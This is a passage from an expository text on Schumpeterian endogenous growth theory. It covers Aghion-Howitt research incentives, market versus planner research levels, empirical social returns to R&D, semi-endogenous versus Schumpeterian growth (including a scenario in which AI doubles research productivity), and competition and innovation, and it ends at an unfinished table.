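They also hold the interest rate at 7%, as the basic model does. The Nobel Prize's popular background describes how households' savings pay for research, the interest rate affects how much they save, and growth affects the interest rate. People who expect to be much richer later want to borrow now, which raises the rate. If the interest rate rose by one point for each extra point of growth, doubling λ would still raise growth, but to about 3.7% instead of 4.0%, and 35% of skilled labour would do research.

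### What raises research and growth

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt restate the results of the 1992 article's first proposition in *Lessons from Schumpeterian Growth Theory*. Research and growth rise with research productivity λ, the step size γ and the supply of labour N, and they fall with the curvature α and the discount rate, which here equals r. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter of the baseline economy at a time.

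| Economy | Research labour | Expected life of a monopoly | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.29 | 17 years | 1.5% |
| λ = 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.38 | 6.6 years | 4.0% |
| γ = 1.35 instead of 1.3 | 0.36 | 14 years | 2.2% |
| N = 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.34 | 15 years | 1.8% |
| r = 5% instead of 7% | 0.34 | 15 years | 1.8% |
| α = 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 0.21 | 24 years | 1.1% |

A larger step has a strong effect on growth because it works in three ways. It raises the next monopolist's profit relative to the wage a researcher gives up today. It also lets the monopolist charge a higher markup, as long as the innovation remains nondrastic, and makes each innovation add more to output.

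A larger supply of skilled labour lowers the wage, which makes research cheaper. It also lets the next monopolist hire more workers and sell more, which makes research more rewarding. The model therefore predicts that more skilled labour leads to faster growth. Many economists reject this prediction, since the number of researchers has grown enormously without a matching rise in the growth rate.

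A lower interest rate makes future profits more valuable. A higher α reduces the monopolist's profit per worker. At α = 0.6, competition from the old version of the product limits the price to 1.55 times cost, instead of 1.69.

Some monopoly profit is necessary for any growth at all. The first unit of research labour is worth hiring only if λγmN is greater than r, so m has to exceed

r/(λγN)

In the baseline economy, the minimum markup is 0.07/0.26, or about 0.27, so research would stop if something held the monopolist's price below 1.27 times its cost. The minimum is 0.40 in the earlier example. It falls to 0.13 in the baseline economy when λ doubles, so an economy with more productive research can grow with less market power. The size of each improvement matters too. At α = 0.5 and the baseline values of λ and r, nobody would do research for an improvement of less than about 14%, because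 the old version would hold the price too close to cost.

The model also predicts that economies with more firm turnover grow faster, because each innovation replaces the leading firm and every parameter in the table moves the rate of innovation, λn, and the growth rate in the same direction. *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2015) lists this as the model's first distinct prediction, and Aghion's Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, relates it to the difference between Europe and the United States. American industries with more closures tend to have faster productivity growth, which fits the prediction.

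Data on firm closures are not enough to measure λn either, because firms such as restaurants and shops often close for reasons other than a better product. According to the popular background, more than 10% of American firms close every year. If better products caused every closure, growth of 1.5% a year would need steps of only about 16%. If they caused only a third, the steps would have to be about 57%.

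### Many industries

Real economies grow far more smoothly than an economy with a single product would. Economists usually account for this by dividing production among many industries, each with its own leading firm and its own random innovations. Aghion and colleagues work through a version in which the log of total output is the average of the industries' log outputs.

Suppose there are 40 equally large industries, each with the baseline economy's innovation rate of 0.058 a year and steps of 1.3. An innovation in one industry then raises total output by about 0.7%. Two or three industries innovate in a typical year. Growth still averages 1.5% a year, but its standard deviation falls from 6.3 percentage points to 1.0. With a very large number of industries, almost exactly 5.8% of them innovate each year, and total output grows at λn·ln γ with no visible randomness, although individual firms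 still lose their markets without warning.

The smoothing depends on innovations being independent across industries. A technology that improves many industries at once, as electricity did, would still make total output jump or speed up.

In the version with one-period patents, every industry has the same chance of an innovation. Patents are worth more in industries with better technology, but Aghion and colleagues assume that the cost of research rises in proportion to an industry's productivity, so the larger reward and the larger cost cancel. Without this assumption, the most advanced industries would attract more research and keep pulling further ahead.

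The growth formula still holds with many industries, but with the baseline numbers nobody would do research. Buyers in this version spend a fixed amount on each product, so a step of 1.3 allows a markup of only 30%, compared with 69% in the baseline economy. A single industry's innovation also hardly changes the wage or total spending, so the new leader's profit is no larger than its predecessor's. A monopolist's profit does grow until it is replaced, because improvements in other industries raise total spending, but not enough to offset these two differences.

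With λ = 0.4, research becomes worthwhile and employs about 12% of skilled labour. A monopoly lasts 21 years on average, and growth is 1.3% a year, a third of the 4.0% in the single-industry economy with the same λ. The direction of each effect in the table is more reliable than its size, which depends heavily on how buyers respond to prices and on how many industries innovate separately.

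## Why the market may do too much or too little research

In the baseline economy, the market puts about 29% of skilled labour in research. Economists judge whether this is the right amount by comparing it with the choice of an imaginary social planner, who assigns workers directly and aims to maximize the discounted sum of everyone's consumption. Depending on the model's parameters, the planner may want far more research than the market provides, or none at all.

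### The planner's choice

People consume all of the final good, so welfare is the discounted value of expected output. Output today is A(N − n)^α and expected output grows at λn(γ − 1) a year, which makes welfare

U = A(N − n)^α/(r − λn(γ − 1))

as long as r is above that growth rate. More research lowers the top of this fraction and also the bottom. The planner's best n satisfies

1 = λ(γ − 1)(1/α)(N − n)/(r − λn(γ − 1))

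while the research arbitrage condition, when innovations are drastic, is

1 = λγ((1 − α)/α)(N − n)/(r + λn)

The planner's condition gives n = (N − αr/(λ(γ − 1)))/(1 − α). With the baseline numbers (γ = 1.3, α = 0.5, r = 7%, λ = 0.2 and N = 1), the planner would put 83% of skilled labour in research. An innovation would then arrive every 6 years on average, compared with every 17 under the market, and growth would be 4.4% a year instead of 1.5%. Output would start about half as high as under the market and take roughly 25 years to catch up, but in discounted terms the planner's economy is worth 28% more.

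Few people would accept that bargain, which is optimal in the model only because an extra unit of consumption is assumed to be equally valuable to rich and poor generations. A common alternative assumes that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone, however rich they are. If people also discount future wellbeing at 7%, the planner would put 33% of skilled labour into research and the market puts in 20%, so the market still does too little research, but the gap is much smaller.

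### Four differences between the market and the planner

The table shows the average effect of having 1% of the skilled workforce do research for a year, first for society and then for the firm that pays for it. It uses the baseline economy at the market's level of research, with output set at 100 a year.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain if the research succeeds | 30 | 26.5 |
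| Discount rate for that gain | 5.3% | 12.8% |
| Value of an innovation | 569 | 208 |
| Average benefit of the research | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| Cost of the research | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The firm breaks even, while society gets back 1.6 times what it gives up. Four effects explain the difference.

Later innovators use existing knowledge for free. An innovation that raises productivity by 30% also raises the starting point for every later one, so its benefit never ends and grows with each innovation that follows. The planner therefore discounts the benefit at r − λn(γ − 1). The firm discounts at r + λn, because its profit stops when a later innovation replaces its own. This pushes the market towards too little research.

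The innovator also cannot capture all the surplus from its product, which again leads to too little research. The new version raises output from 100 to 130 a year, but the innovator's monopoly profit is only 26.5 of that 130, and the rest goes to the workers who make the intermediate and final goods.

Business stealing has the opposite effect. The innovator counts its whole profit as a gain, but the planner subtracts the output of the version the innovation replaces, which leaves 30. The planner's condition therefore contains γ − 1 where the market's contains γ.

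The fourth effect is the monopoly distortion of wages. The monopolist charges 1.69 times the wage for what a worker makes, so the wage is well below what that worker adds to final output. Research firms hire at the same wage. They pay 0.42 for labour that would have added 0.70 to output in manufacturing, so they do more research than they would if they had to pay 0.70.

### When the market does too much

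The planner wants no research if γ = √2 (about 1.41), α = 0.5 and r = 0.83λN, but the market puts 24% of skilled labour in research. With r at 7% and N = 1, λ is about 0.084. Starting from no research, moving 1% of skilled workers into it would reduce output by 0.500 units out of 100 and bring an average benefit of 0.499. A firm would pay only 0.25 in wages for an average reward of 0.43, so it does the research.

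Welfare in this economy is only about 1% lower than it would be with no research. With the same γ and α, excessive research lowers welfare by at most about 2% at any interest rate, far less than the loss from too little research in the baseline economy.

Economists have usually blamed business stealing when the market does too much research. *What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?* (Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2014) shows that business stealing cannot be the cause on its own. Suppose that yearly sales of a product are 100 minus its price. The incumbent's unit cost is 50 and its nearest rival's is 60, so it charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 400. An entrant then finds a way to make the product for 40. It charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 500. Buyers gain 450 from the lower price and the incumbent loses its 400. Society's net gain is 500 + 450 − 400 = 550, which is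 more than the entrant's profit.

The incumbent's 400 has gone to buyers. The entrant's profit of 500 comes entirely from saving 10 on each of 50 units. Calling this "stealing" is misleading, since the entrant takes the incumbent's customers but earns its profit from the value it adds. Denicolò and Zanchettin prove that, in the Aghion-Howitt model, an innovation's yearly gain to society always exceeds the innovator's yearly profit. In the economy where the planner wants no research, the gain is 41 and the profit is 35 for every 100 of output.

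The excess must then come from the monopoly distortion. Denicolò and Zanchettin remove this distortion with a tax on research labour equal to the monopolist's markup, so that research firms pay the full cost of the workers they hire. They prove that the market then never does too much research. In the example with γ = √2, the tax would be 100% and would stop research, as the planner would choose. In the baseline economy, the tax would be 69% and would cut research from 29% of skilled labour to 12%, even though the market already does too little.

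Too much research also becomes impossible in a version of the model where firms buy research with the final good instead of scarce labour. Denicolò and Zanchettin conclude that the distortion probably comes from special modelling assumptions. That may go too far, because the supply of researchers responds slowly to pay. But the distortion would matter much only if the researchers' alternative jobs were at firms with large markups.

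Denicolò and Zanchettin regard congestion as the only robust cause of excessive research. Several teams may chase the same discovery, so doubling research effort does not double the number of innovations. Each firm ignores that its own effort makes the others' less productive. The basic model excludes congestion by assuming that innovations arrive at a rate λn, proportional to the amount of research n. Denicolò and Zanchettin cite estimates that a 1% rise in research raises innovation by about 0.5%, so doubling research would raise innovation by only about 40%.

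### Innovations that are too small

Aghion and Howitt also let firms choose the size of an innovation, with larger steps less likely to succeed. When innovations are drastic, the innovator's profit is proportional to γ, so a firm compares projects by γ times the chance of success. The planner uses γ − 1 instead of γ, because part of a new product's output only replaces the output of the old one.

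Given a choice between a step of 1.5 and a step of 2, the planner prefers the larger one if its chance of success is at least half as high as the smaller one's. A firm prefers it only if the chance is at least three quarters as high. If the chance falls between these two thresholds, firms choose the smaller step although society would gain more from the larger one.

The bias towards small steps is much weaker when innovations are nondrastic, because a larger step then also lets the firm charge a higher markup. For a choice between steps of 1.1 and 1.3 with α = 0.5, the planner accepts the larger step if its chance of success is at least 33% of the smaller one's, while a firm requires at least 36%. Firms therefore still lean towards steps that are slightly too small.

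If incumbents produce most improvements, as the American evidence suggests, the bias towards small steps should be weaker than in the basic model. Because of the replacement effect, an incumbent ranks drastic innovations by γ − 1 times the chance of success, as the planner does, so it judges the size of a step better than an outsider does.

### Estimates of the social return

Whether real economies do too little research depends on the size of each effect. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separately estimated two of these effects for American firms. One firm's research may help firms that use similar technology and hurt firms that sell competing products. The researchers could tell these effects apart because some firms share a technology but not a market. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and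 state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons other than a firm's own prospects. They found that society's return on research was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They measured how close two firms are in technology by comparing how their patents are spread across 426 classes, and how close they are in product markets by comparing their sales in each industry. For each firm, they then added up the research of all the others, weighted by closeness.

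By their estimates, a firm that adds $100 to its stock of research raises its own output by about $3.50 a year and other firms' output by about $54. It also takes about $10 a year from its competitors. The yearly return is therefore 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% in the earlier study. Business stealing accounts for about three quarters of the firm's return, but it is small compared with what other firms gain from the knowledge.

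These figures rest on strong simplifications. Lucking and colleagues treat all firms as the same size and equally connected, and assume that half of the fall in rivals' market value comes from lost output and half from lower prices. When they used tax changes to isolate cause and effect, the estimated benefit to other firms' market value fell by two thirds, but the estimated benefit to their productivity did not. Social returns stayed close to 60% over the thirty years, which suggests that the gap is not specific to one period.

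A second approach is to build a model with all the main effects and choose its parameters to match the data. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, did this for a model in which each new product is partly an addition and partly a replacement. In their main example, the market spends 6.6% of output on research, while the best share ranges from 6.5% if duplication of effort is severe to 17% if there is none. They think severe duplication is unlikely given the evidence, and the best share is 11% at the highest degree of duplication they consider plausible.

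They also calculated how research spending would change if firms took account of one effect at a time.

| Effect that firms take into account | Change in research spending |
|---|---|
| The surplus that goes to buyers | +140% |
| Knowledge that later researchers use | +16% to +36% |
| Replacement of existing products | −24% |
| Duplicated effort | 0% to −75% |

The uncaptured surplus matters most. In this model, the market does too much research only when duplication is severe and the interest rate is high. The model leaves out taxes and subsidies, but Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, used estimated returns from economies that already had them. They conservatively estimated that the best level of research is at least two to four times the actual level.

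A simple calculation for the whole economy supports the same conclusion. If research costs 3% of output and produces growth of 1.5% a year, then at an interest rate of 7% one year's growth is worth about 21% of a year's output, or seven times its cost. This calculation credits research with all growth and ignores the time and investment that new ideas need to spread. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who wrote the two studies with Williams) and Summers adjusted for delays, capital investment and several other factors, and still found benefits many times the cost. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* also reports that the other methods broadly agree that social returns are large. Jones and Summers's figure is an average over all research, and the next project a subsidy would pay for may be worth less, so the figure is weaker evidence for how much to expand research than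 for whether research has been worth its cost.

### Subsidies and patents

The estimates support subsidizing research but give less guidance on how large the subsidy should be. In the baseline economy, the government would have to pay 87% of researchers' wages to reach the planner's 83%. The 87% figure depends on the planner's extreme patience about consumption, so it is no guide to policy. Where it is hard to increase the number of researchers, a subsidy would also go largely into higher salaries, at least for some years.

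Stronger patents could not close the gap in the baseline economy. If a patent also stopped the previous holder from selling the old version, the monopolist could charge its full markup of 100% instead of 69%. Research would rise from 29% of skilled labour to 41%, still half of what the planner would choose. The monopoly would remain temporary, and later innovators would still use the knowledge without paying. Making them pay earlier inventors would reward those inventors for the knowledge, but it would also reduce the profit from the next innovation.

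Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms has lower social returns, because these firms work more in technological niches where few others can use what they learn. This weakens one argument for giving small firms more generous tax credits, although they may need help for other reasons, such as difficulty in borrowing. Denicolò and Zanchettin add that models with the monopoly distortion may understate the case for subsidizing large innovations, because the distortion grows with the size of the innovation.

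### Harms that the welfare measure leaves out

The planner in the model cares only about consumption. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, objects that growth theorists rarely explain why more growth is desirable, and that they neglect energy, materials and species loss. He points out that the world's use of raw materials has risen closely with economic output. He also worries about innovations that serve surveillance or destroy something valuable, such as the advertising income that paid for newspapers. The basic model cannot represent a harmful innovation, because every new version raises output by the same factor and only output counts.

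Counting the damage that innovations cause could change the conclusion from too little research to too much. Suppose each innovation in the baseline economy raises output by 30% but causes damage that nobody pays for, cancelling a third of the gain. Welfare then rises by 20% with each innovation, and the planner would put 25% of skilled labour into research, slightly less than the market's 29%. Estimates of the social returns to research also leave out such damage, because they measure what research adds to firms' output.

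Aghion and Howitt answered the environmental objection in their 2023 article. They write that during the first French lockdown of 2020, output fell by 35% but carbon dioxide emissions fell by only 8%, so shrinking the economy is a costly way to cut emissions. They would rather steer innovation towards clean technology through carbon taxes, research subsidies and pressure from consumers. Firms that have innovated in dirty technologies tend to continue with them. New firms have no such history, so creative destruction can help shift innovation towards clean technology.

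Naudé calls this a magical trick. He argues that it assumes clean inputs can easily replace dirty ones, and that more efficient use of a resource often leads people to use more of it. The lockdown comparison is also weak evidence about the effects of several decades of slower growth, since it involves a sudden two-month closure of shops and offices. But Naudé's record of rising material use comes largely from a period when firms paid little or nothing for the damage they caused, so it does not show what a high carbon tax would do.

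If the harm comes from particular technologies, taxing them is better than cutting all research, which would also delay cleaner substitutes. Output figures leave out benefits as well as harms. Jones and Summers include better health among their adjustments, because a medicine that adds years to people's lives may add little to measured output.

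## Whether more research means permanently faster growth

The planner wants so much research partly because more research raises growth for as long as people keep doing it. For the same reason, the model predicts that an economy with more skilled workers will grow faster forever, which does not fit the historical record. Economists have revised the model in two ways, which have different implications for how better research tools would affect growth in the long run.

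### The scale effect

Putting the solution for research labour into the growth formula gives

g = ln γ·(γmλN − r)/(1 + γm)

The workforce N appears only multiplied by λ, so doubling the number of skilled workers raises growth in the baseline economy to 4.0% a year, just as doubling λ does. With five times as many skilled workers, growth would be 11.4% a year. If the workforce grew by 1% a year, it would double in 70 years, and the economy's growth rate would keep rising.

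In the Aghion-Howitt model, more research means permanently faster growth, which economists call the scale effect. It arises because ideas are non-rival, so a larger economy doesn't have to reinvent a design for each additional user. Romer's model and the Grossman-Helpman model also have it. Because ideas cross borders, the relevant workforce is that of all the countries that share their research, so the scale effect does not imply that large countries grow faster than small ones.

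In 1995 Charles Jones compared this prediction with the data. Ha and Howitt (2006) summarize his objection in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but neither output per person nor productivity had grown any faster. In the basic model, growth is proportional to research labour, so a fivefold increase should have raised growth from 1.5% to more than 7%.

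The problem remains when research is measured in other ways. Ha and Howitt report that between 1950 and 2000 the number of researchers grew by 4.2% a year in the United States and by 4.7% in the five largest industrial economies together. American research spending, adjusted for productivity, grew by 3.7% a year. Productivity growth averaged 1.4% and had no upward trend.

### Harder steps or more products

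Jones proposed that each step gets harder as technology advances. Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom developed related models in 1997 and 1998. In Kortum's, researchers draw new techniques at random, so it becomes rarer for a draw to beat the best technique so far. A simple equation for such models is

g = λn·ln γ/A^b

where b is above zero and measures how quickly research gets harder as productivity A rises. With b = 0, the equation is the growth formula of the 1992 model. Growth can stay constant only if research labour rises as fast as A^b, which means that

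g = (growth rate of n)/b

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Firms still choose how much research to do, but their choices do not affect the long-run growth rate.

The number of American researchers grew by 4.2% a year and productivity by 1.4%, which gives b = 3. This means that when productivity doubles, an innovation takes eight times as much research. Research labour cannot outgrow the population forever, and if both grew by 1% a year, long-run growth would be only a third of a percent a year. A research subsidy would raise growth only temporarily, though it would leave people permanently richer. Ha and Howitt point out that in one of Jones's models, about 80% of American growth in the second half of the twentieth century came from temporary causes, such as rising education and a rising share of workers in research.

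The other repair starts from an argument that Alwyn Young made in 1998. A larger population also creates more products, and researchers then have more products to improve. Aghion and Howitt (1998) and Howitt (1999) built this into their model, and several other economists did similar work. In its simplest form,

g = λ(n/Q)·ln γ

where Q is the number of products and grows in proportion to the population. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has ten. When the population has doubled, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, each product still has ten, and growth is the same. The literature calls this the Schumpeterian version.

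In the Schumpeterian version, the size of the workforce no longer affects growth, but the share of workers in research does. If that share rises by a fifth, growth permanently rises by a fifth. Aghion and Howitt accept that research gets more complex. They argue that a richer economy also gives researchers more and better equipment, and that the two effects cancel as long as research spending keeps pace with output.

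Jones objected that this version rests on a "double knife-edge", because the number of products must grow exactly in proportion to the population and rising difficulty must cancel exactly. The objection is weaker if the conditions hold approximately. Suppose that the number of products grows by only 0.9% for each 1% of population growth. If the population grows at 1% a year, the number of researchers per product would rise by 0.1% a year, and growth would take about 700 years to double. That change would be too slow to detect in fifty years of data. A b close to 3 would be a much larger departure from these conditions.

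### Research productivity for single products

In the Schumpeterian version, a fixed number of researchers should keep improving a single product by the same percentage each year, while in the semi-endogenous version their percentage gains should shrink. The two versions are hard to tell apart in data for the whole economy, because research may become less effective per worker or per dollar in either case.

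Bloom, Jones and colleagues (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020) therefore studied particular products as well as the whole economy. They defined research productivity as the yearly growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the 1992 model, this ratio is constant: g/n = λ·ln γ. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers, so the figure also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

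Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving roughly every ten years.

They found similar declines elsewhere. On their narrowest measure, research on corn seed rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. In medicine, research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold from 1970 to the mid-2010s, while approved drugs per researcher fell to about a fifth of the earlier level. Across the American economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. Research productivity has fallen by even more, a factor of 41, because growth has also nearly halved.

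These numbers depend on the estimated cost of a researcher. If the cost of a researcher of a given quality had risen one percentage point a year faster than the wage data suggest, research productivity in the whole economy would have fallen by 4.1% a year instead of about 5%, which is still a very large decline over eight decades.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticize dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years and gradually wears out. The delay between research and growth affects the level of the measure more than its trend. If research effort grows by 4% a year and takes 25 years to affect growth, there are now about 2.7 times as many researchers as there were when the work behind today's growth was done. Research productivity then looks 2.7 times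 too low in every year, but an error that stays the same size cannot make the measure fall 41-fold.

A more serious point is that knowledge wears out. When pests adapt to a resistant crop, researchers have to work just to keep yields where they are, and a larger stock of knowledge may need more of this maintenance. Part of the measured decline could therefore come from maintenance rather than from discoveries getting harder. Either way, steady growth still takes more and more researchers.

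An essay published by the OECD describes a disagreement over whether steady research should be expected to produce a steady growth rate or steady absolute gains. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields started at about 100 bushels per acre, so the same annual gain amounted to 1.5% growth at first and 1.0% by the end. Ideas became harder to find by the first standard, which Bloom and colleagues' study uses, but not by the second.

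Long-run growth should be measured in percentages, because steady growth in income means ever larger absolute gains. A constant absolute gain from constant research is the semi-endogenous equation with b = 1. In the corn example, research on corn seed rose sharply while total agricultural research was flat for much of the period, so the size of the measured decline in research productivity depends heavily on which research is counted.

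The same issue affects the chip result. The blog Nintil argues that the result depends strongly on which firms one includes, above all Intel. A defender of the Schumpeterian version could add that chips are no longer one product, since engineers now design many kinds of processor and memory. But to explain the whole decline, research would have to be spread over about 18 times as many separate lines of work as before, and many of those lines share the same manufacturing improvements.

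### Tests on national data

Ha and Howitt tested the two versions on American data from the early 1950s to 2000. The growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds over this period. Under the semi-endogenous version, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it fell only until about 1975 and then rose. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of output from 1957 to 2000, which fits the Schumpeterian prediction that a stable research share brings stable growth.

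Ha and Howitt also checked which quantities moved together over the long run. Economists call two series cointegrated when both wander over time but never drift far apart. Ha and Howitt found no sign of cointegration between productivity and research effort, which the semi-endogenous version requires, but they did find it between research spending and output, which the Schumpeterian version requires.

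Finally, they fitted both versions to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000, using the actual research figures for the later years. Forecasts from the semi-endogenous version had an average error almost twice as large as the other version's, and kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was speeding up.

The forecasts ended during a computer boom, which makes the Schumpeterian version look better than it should. American productivity growth slowed again from about 2005. Research spending has since risen above 3% of output, which the Schumpeterian version would have predicted would bring faster growth.

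Whether space and defence research is counted also matters, because it made up more than half of American research spending in some years. Without it, the research share rose steadily through the half-century, which Ha and Howitt acknowledge fits the semi-endogenous version better. They include it because computing and aircraft owe much to military research, and they report that their cointegration and forecasting results mostly hold either way.

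Later tests have had mixed results. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 of them. Nine supported the Schumpeterian version, one supported the semi-endogenous version, and three supported a hybrid in which research gets harder and the number of products grows, but more slowly than the population. The other four fitted no version well or were inconclusive. Within South African manufacturing, *Accounting for Productivity Growth* reports support for the Schumpeterian version in chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel, but not in the other sectors.

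Herzer argues that much of the evidence for the Schumpeterian version is unreliable. Many studies use patents to measure knowledge, although the number of patents has grown much faster than output since the 1980s. Others use estimates to fill long gaps in the data on researchers. The statistical tests can also mislead. In Jones's data, the share of American workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, yet a standard test classifies that share as having no lasting trend when it looks back one year, but not when it looks back four.

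A link between research spending and growth doesn't show which version is right either. In the semi-endogenous version, a rising research share also raises growth, but only while the share is rising.

Herzer then ran new tests on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1981 to 2014, measuring research by the number of researchers instead of spending. The share of workers in research rose in every country, but productivity growth did not rise lastingly in any of them. Productivity and the number of researchers moved together over the long run, as the semi-endogenous version requires, but the number of researchers and employment did not. But the American test uses only 34 yearly observations, and neither version fits when he measures research by spending.

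The evidence as a whole favours the semi-endogenous version. The strongest evidence is the decline in research productivity for single products, which the Schumpeterian version does not predict and which does not depend on long-run statistical tests. The rise in research shares without faster growth also supports it. More of the published tests support the Schumpeterian version, but they mostly rely on data or methods that Herzer has good reasons to question. Researchers probably do spread over more products as economies grow, so the Schumpeterian version may be partly right, but this is much less likely to explain the whole decline in research productivity.

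### Doubling research productivity once

Suppose AI tools double λ and then stop improving. Assume growth was 1.5% a year beforehand and research labour follows the same path as it would have without AI. Growth then jumps to 3.0% in both versions. In the Schumpeterian version it stays there, and it would be higher still if the better prospects drew more workers into research, as they do in the baseline economy.

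In the semi-endogenous version, the extra innovations make later ones harder to find, and growth falls back to 1.5%. With b = 3, it is down to 2.2% after ten years and 1.8% after 25. Productivity and incomes end up permanently 26% higher than they would have been, a factor of 2^(1/b), but they grow no faster in the long run.

The value of b matters a great deal here, but the data do not determine it well. Herzer's equation allows for duplicated effort by raising n to a power σ below one. For the United States, he estimates σ at 0.13 and b at 0.34. Research labour then has to grow b/σ, or about 2.7, times as fast as productivity, which is close to the ratio of 3 in Ha and Howitt's data. The ratio is fairly well established, but the separate estimates of σ and b are less credible. With σ = 0.13, doubling the number of researchers would increase innovation by only 9%, compared with about 40%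 in the estimates that Denicolò and Zanchettin cite.

If b were as low as 0.34, one doubling of λ would raise growth for centuries. The table shows productivity after the doubling as a multiple of what it would have been without it.

| Years after λ doubles | Schumpeterian version | Semi-endogenous, b = 0.34 | Semi-endogenous, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
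| 50 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.26 |
| Eventually | no limit | 7.5 | 1.26 |

The three columns are close for the first decade, so early data on AI and productivity could not show which version is right. After fifty years, the two semi-endogenous columns differ from each other by more than the Schumpeterian column differs from the one with the lower value of b. Over that period, how long growth takes to return to its old rate matters more than whether it eventually does.

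Repeated improvements in research productivity, unlike a single one, can keep growth permanently higher. In the semi-endogenous version with b = 3, growth depends on how fast the product λn rises, so a 4.5% annual rise in λ has the same effect on growth as a 4.5% annual rise in the research workforce. To hold growth at 3.0% permanently, λn would have to rise by 9% a year, doubling about every eight years. Better tools could in principle produce that increase, and so could research effort that grows because machines do the research.

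The two versions also differ on how long monopolies last. In the baseline economy, doubling λ with research labour unchanged cuts the expected life of a monopoly from 17 years to about nine. In the Schumpeterian version, it stays at about nine. In the semi-endogenous version with b = 3, after 25 years it has risen back to about 15, because the next innovation has become harder to find.

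## How competition affects innovation

In the basic Aghion-Howitt model, anything that makes a monopoly less profitable, such as a higher α, reduces research, so market power should be good for growth. But when Stephen Nickell, and later Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen, studied British firms in the 1990s, they found that more competition was associated with more innovation.

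Aghion and Howitt traced the conflict to the assumption that outsiders do all the research. An outsider that innovates gains the whole profit of the new monopoly, which competition can only reduce. An incumbent already earns a profit, so it gains only the increase, and competition can make that increase larger. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 now and would earn 20 with a better product. If tougher competition cuts these profits to 4 and 18, the gain from innovating rises from 10 to 14.

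### Catching up before leading

In the basic model, a newcomer overtakes the incumbent directly. Aghion, Howitt and several co-authors later developed step-by-step models, in which a firm that has fallen behind (a laggard) must match the leader's technology before it can overtake. They reasoned that firms can gain some know-how only by doing the research themselves.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a version of the model in which every industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. If the leader innovates again, the laggard learns the leader's previous technology for free, so the gap never exceeds one step and the leader has no reason to do research. The laggard sells nothing. Buyers spend a fixed amount on each industry's product, so the leader's yearly profit π is again a share 1 − 1/γ of sales, or 23% with the baseline step of γ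 = 1.3.

Two level firms make identical products at the same cost. They make no profit if they compete fully on price, and π/2 each if they collude perfectly. The strength of competition, Δ, runs from 1/2 for perfect collusion to 1 for full price competition, and each level firm earns (1 − Δ)π.

A firm that innovates at a rate of z a year spends z²/2 on research, so each increase in the rate costs more than the last. Level firms choose a rate s and laggards choose a rate c. Laggards also catch up by copying, at a rate h, without doing research.

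### The two effects

Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the values of a firm that leads, is level or lags. The reasoning that gave the value of a patent now gives three equations:

rV₁ = π − (c + h)(V₁ − V₀)

rV₀ = (1 − Δ)π + s(V₁ − V₀) − s(V₀ − V₋₁) − s²/2

rV₋₁ = (c + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − c²/2

The leader collects π until the laggard catches up. A level firm may pull ahead, but its rival may do so first. Each firm raises its innovation rate until a further increase would cost as much as it is worth, which happens when s = V₁ − V₀ and c = V₀ − V₋₁. Substituting these and subtracting one equation from another gives

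s²/2 + (r + h)s = Δπ

c²/2 + (r + h + s)c = (1 − Δ)π + s²/2

In the first equation, stronger competition raises s. Level firms earn little when competition is tough, so they have more to gain from getting ahead. Economists call this the escape-competition effect.

The second equation contains a discouragement effect, which Aghion, Bloom and colleagues call the Schumpeterian effect. A laggard that innovates only draws level with its rival, and competition reduces the profit of level firms. Competition also makes the rival quicker to pull ahead again. The term s²/2 has the opposite effect, because a firm that has drawn level may later take the lead, but it usually only weakens the discouragement.

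Aghion and Howitt compare the two effects to what happens when a very good student joins a class. The other top students work harder to stay ahead, while those at the bottom become discouraged.

### The changing mix of industries

A level industry becomes unlevel at a rate of 2s, because either firm can innovate, and an unlevel one becomes level at a rate of c + h. Competition raises the first rate and usually lowers the second, so a more competitive economy has fewer level industries. It therefore has fewer firms that competition encourages to innovate and more that it discourages.

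The next table uses the baseline values γ = 1.3 and r = 7%. Laggards copy at a rate of 5% a year, and the leader's profit is 0.02, in the same units as the research cost z²/2. An industry advances one step each time it goes from level to unlevel and back, so growth is the average number of these cycles per year times ln γ.

| Competition, Δ | Innovation rate of each level firm, per year | Rate at which laggards catch up, per year | Share of industries that are level | Average growth |
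|---|---|---|---|---|
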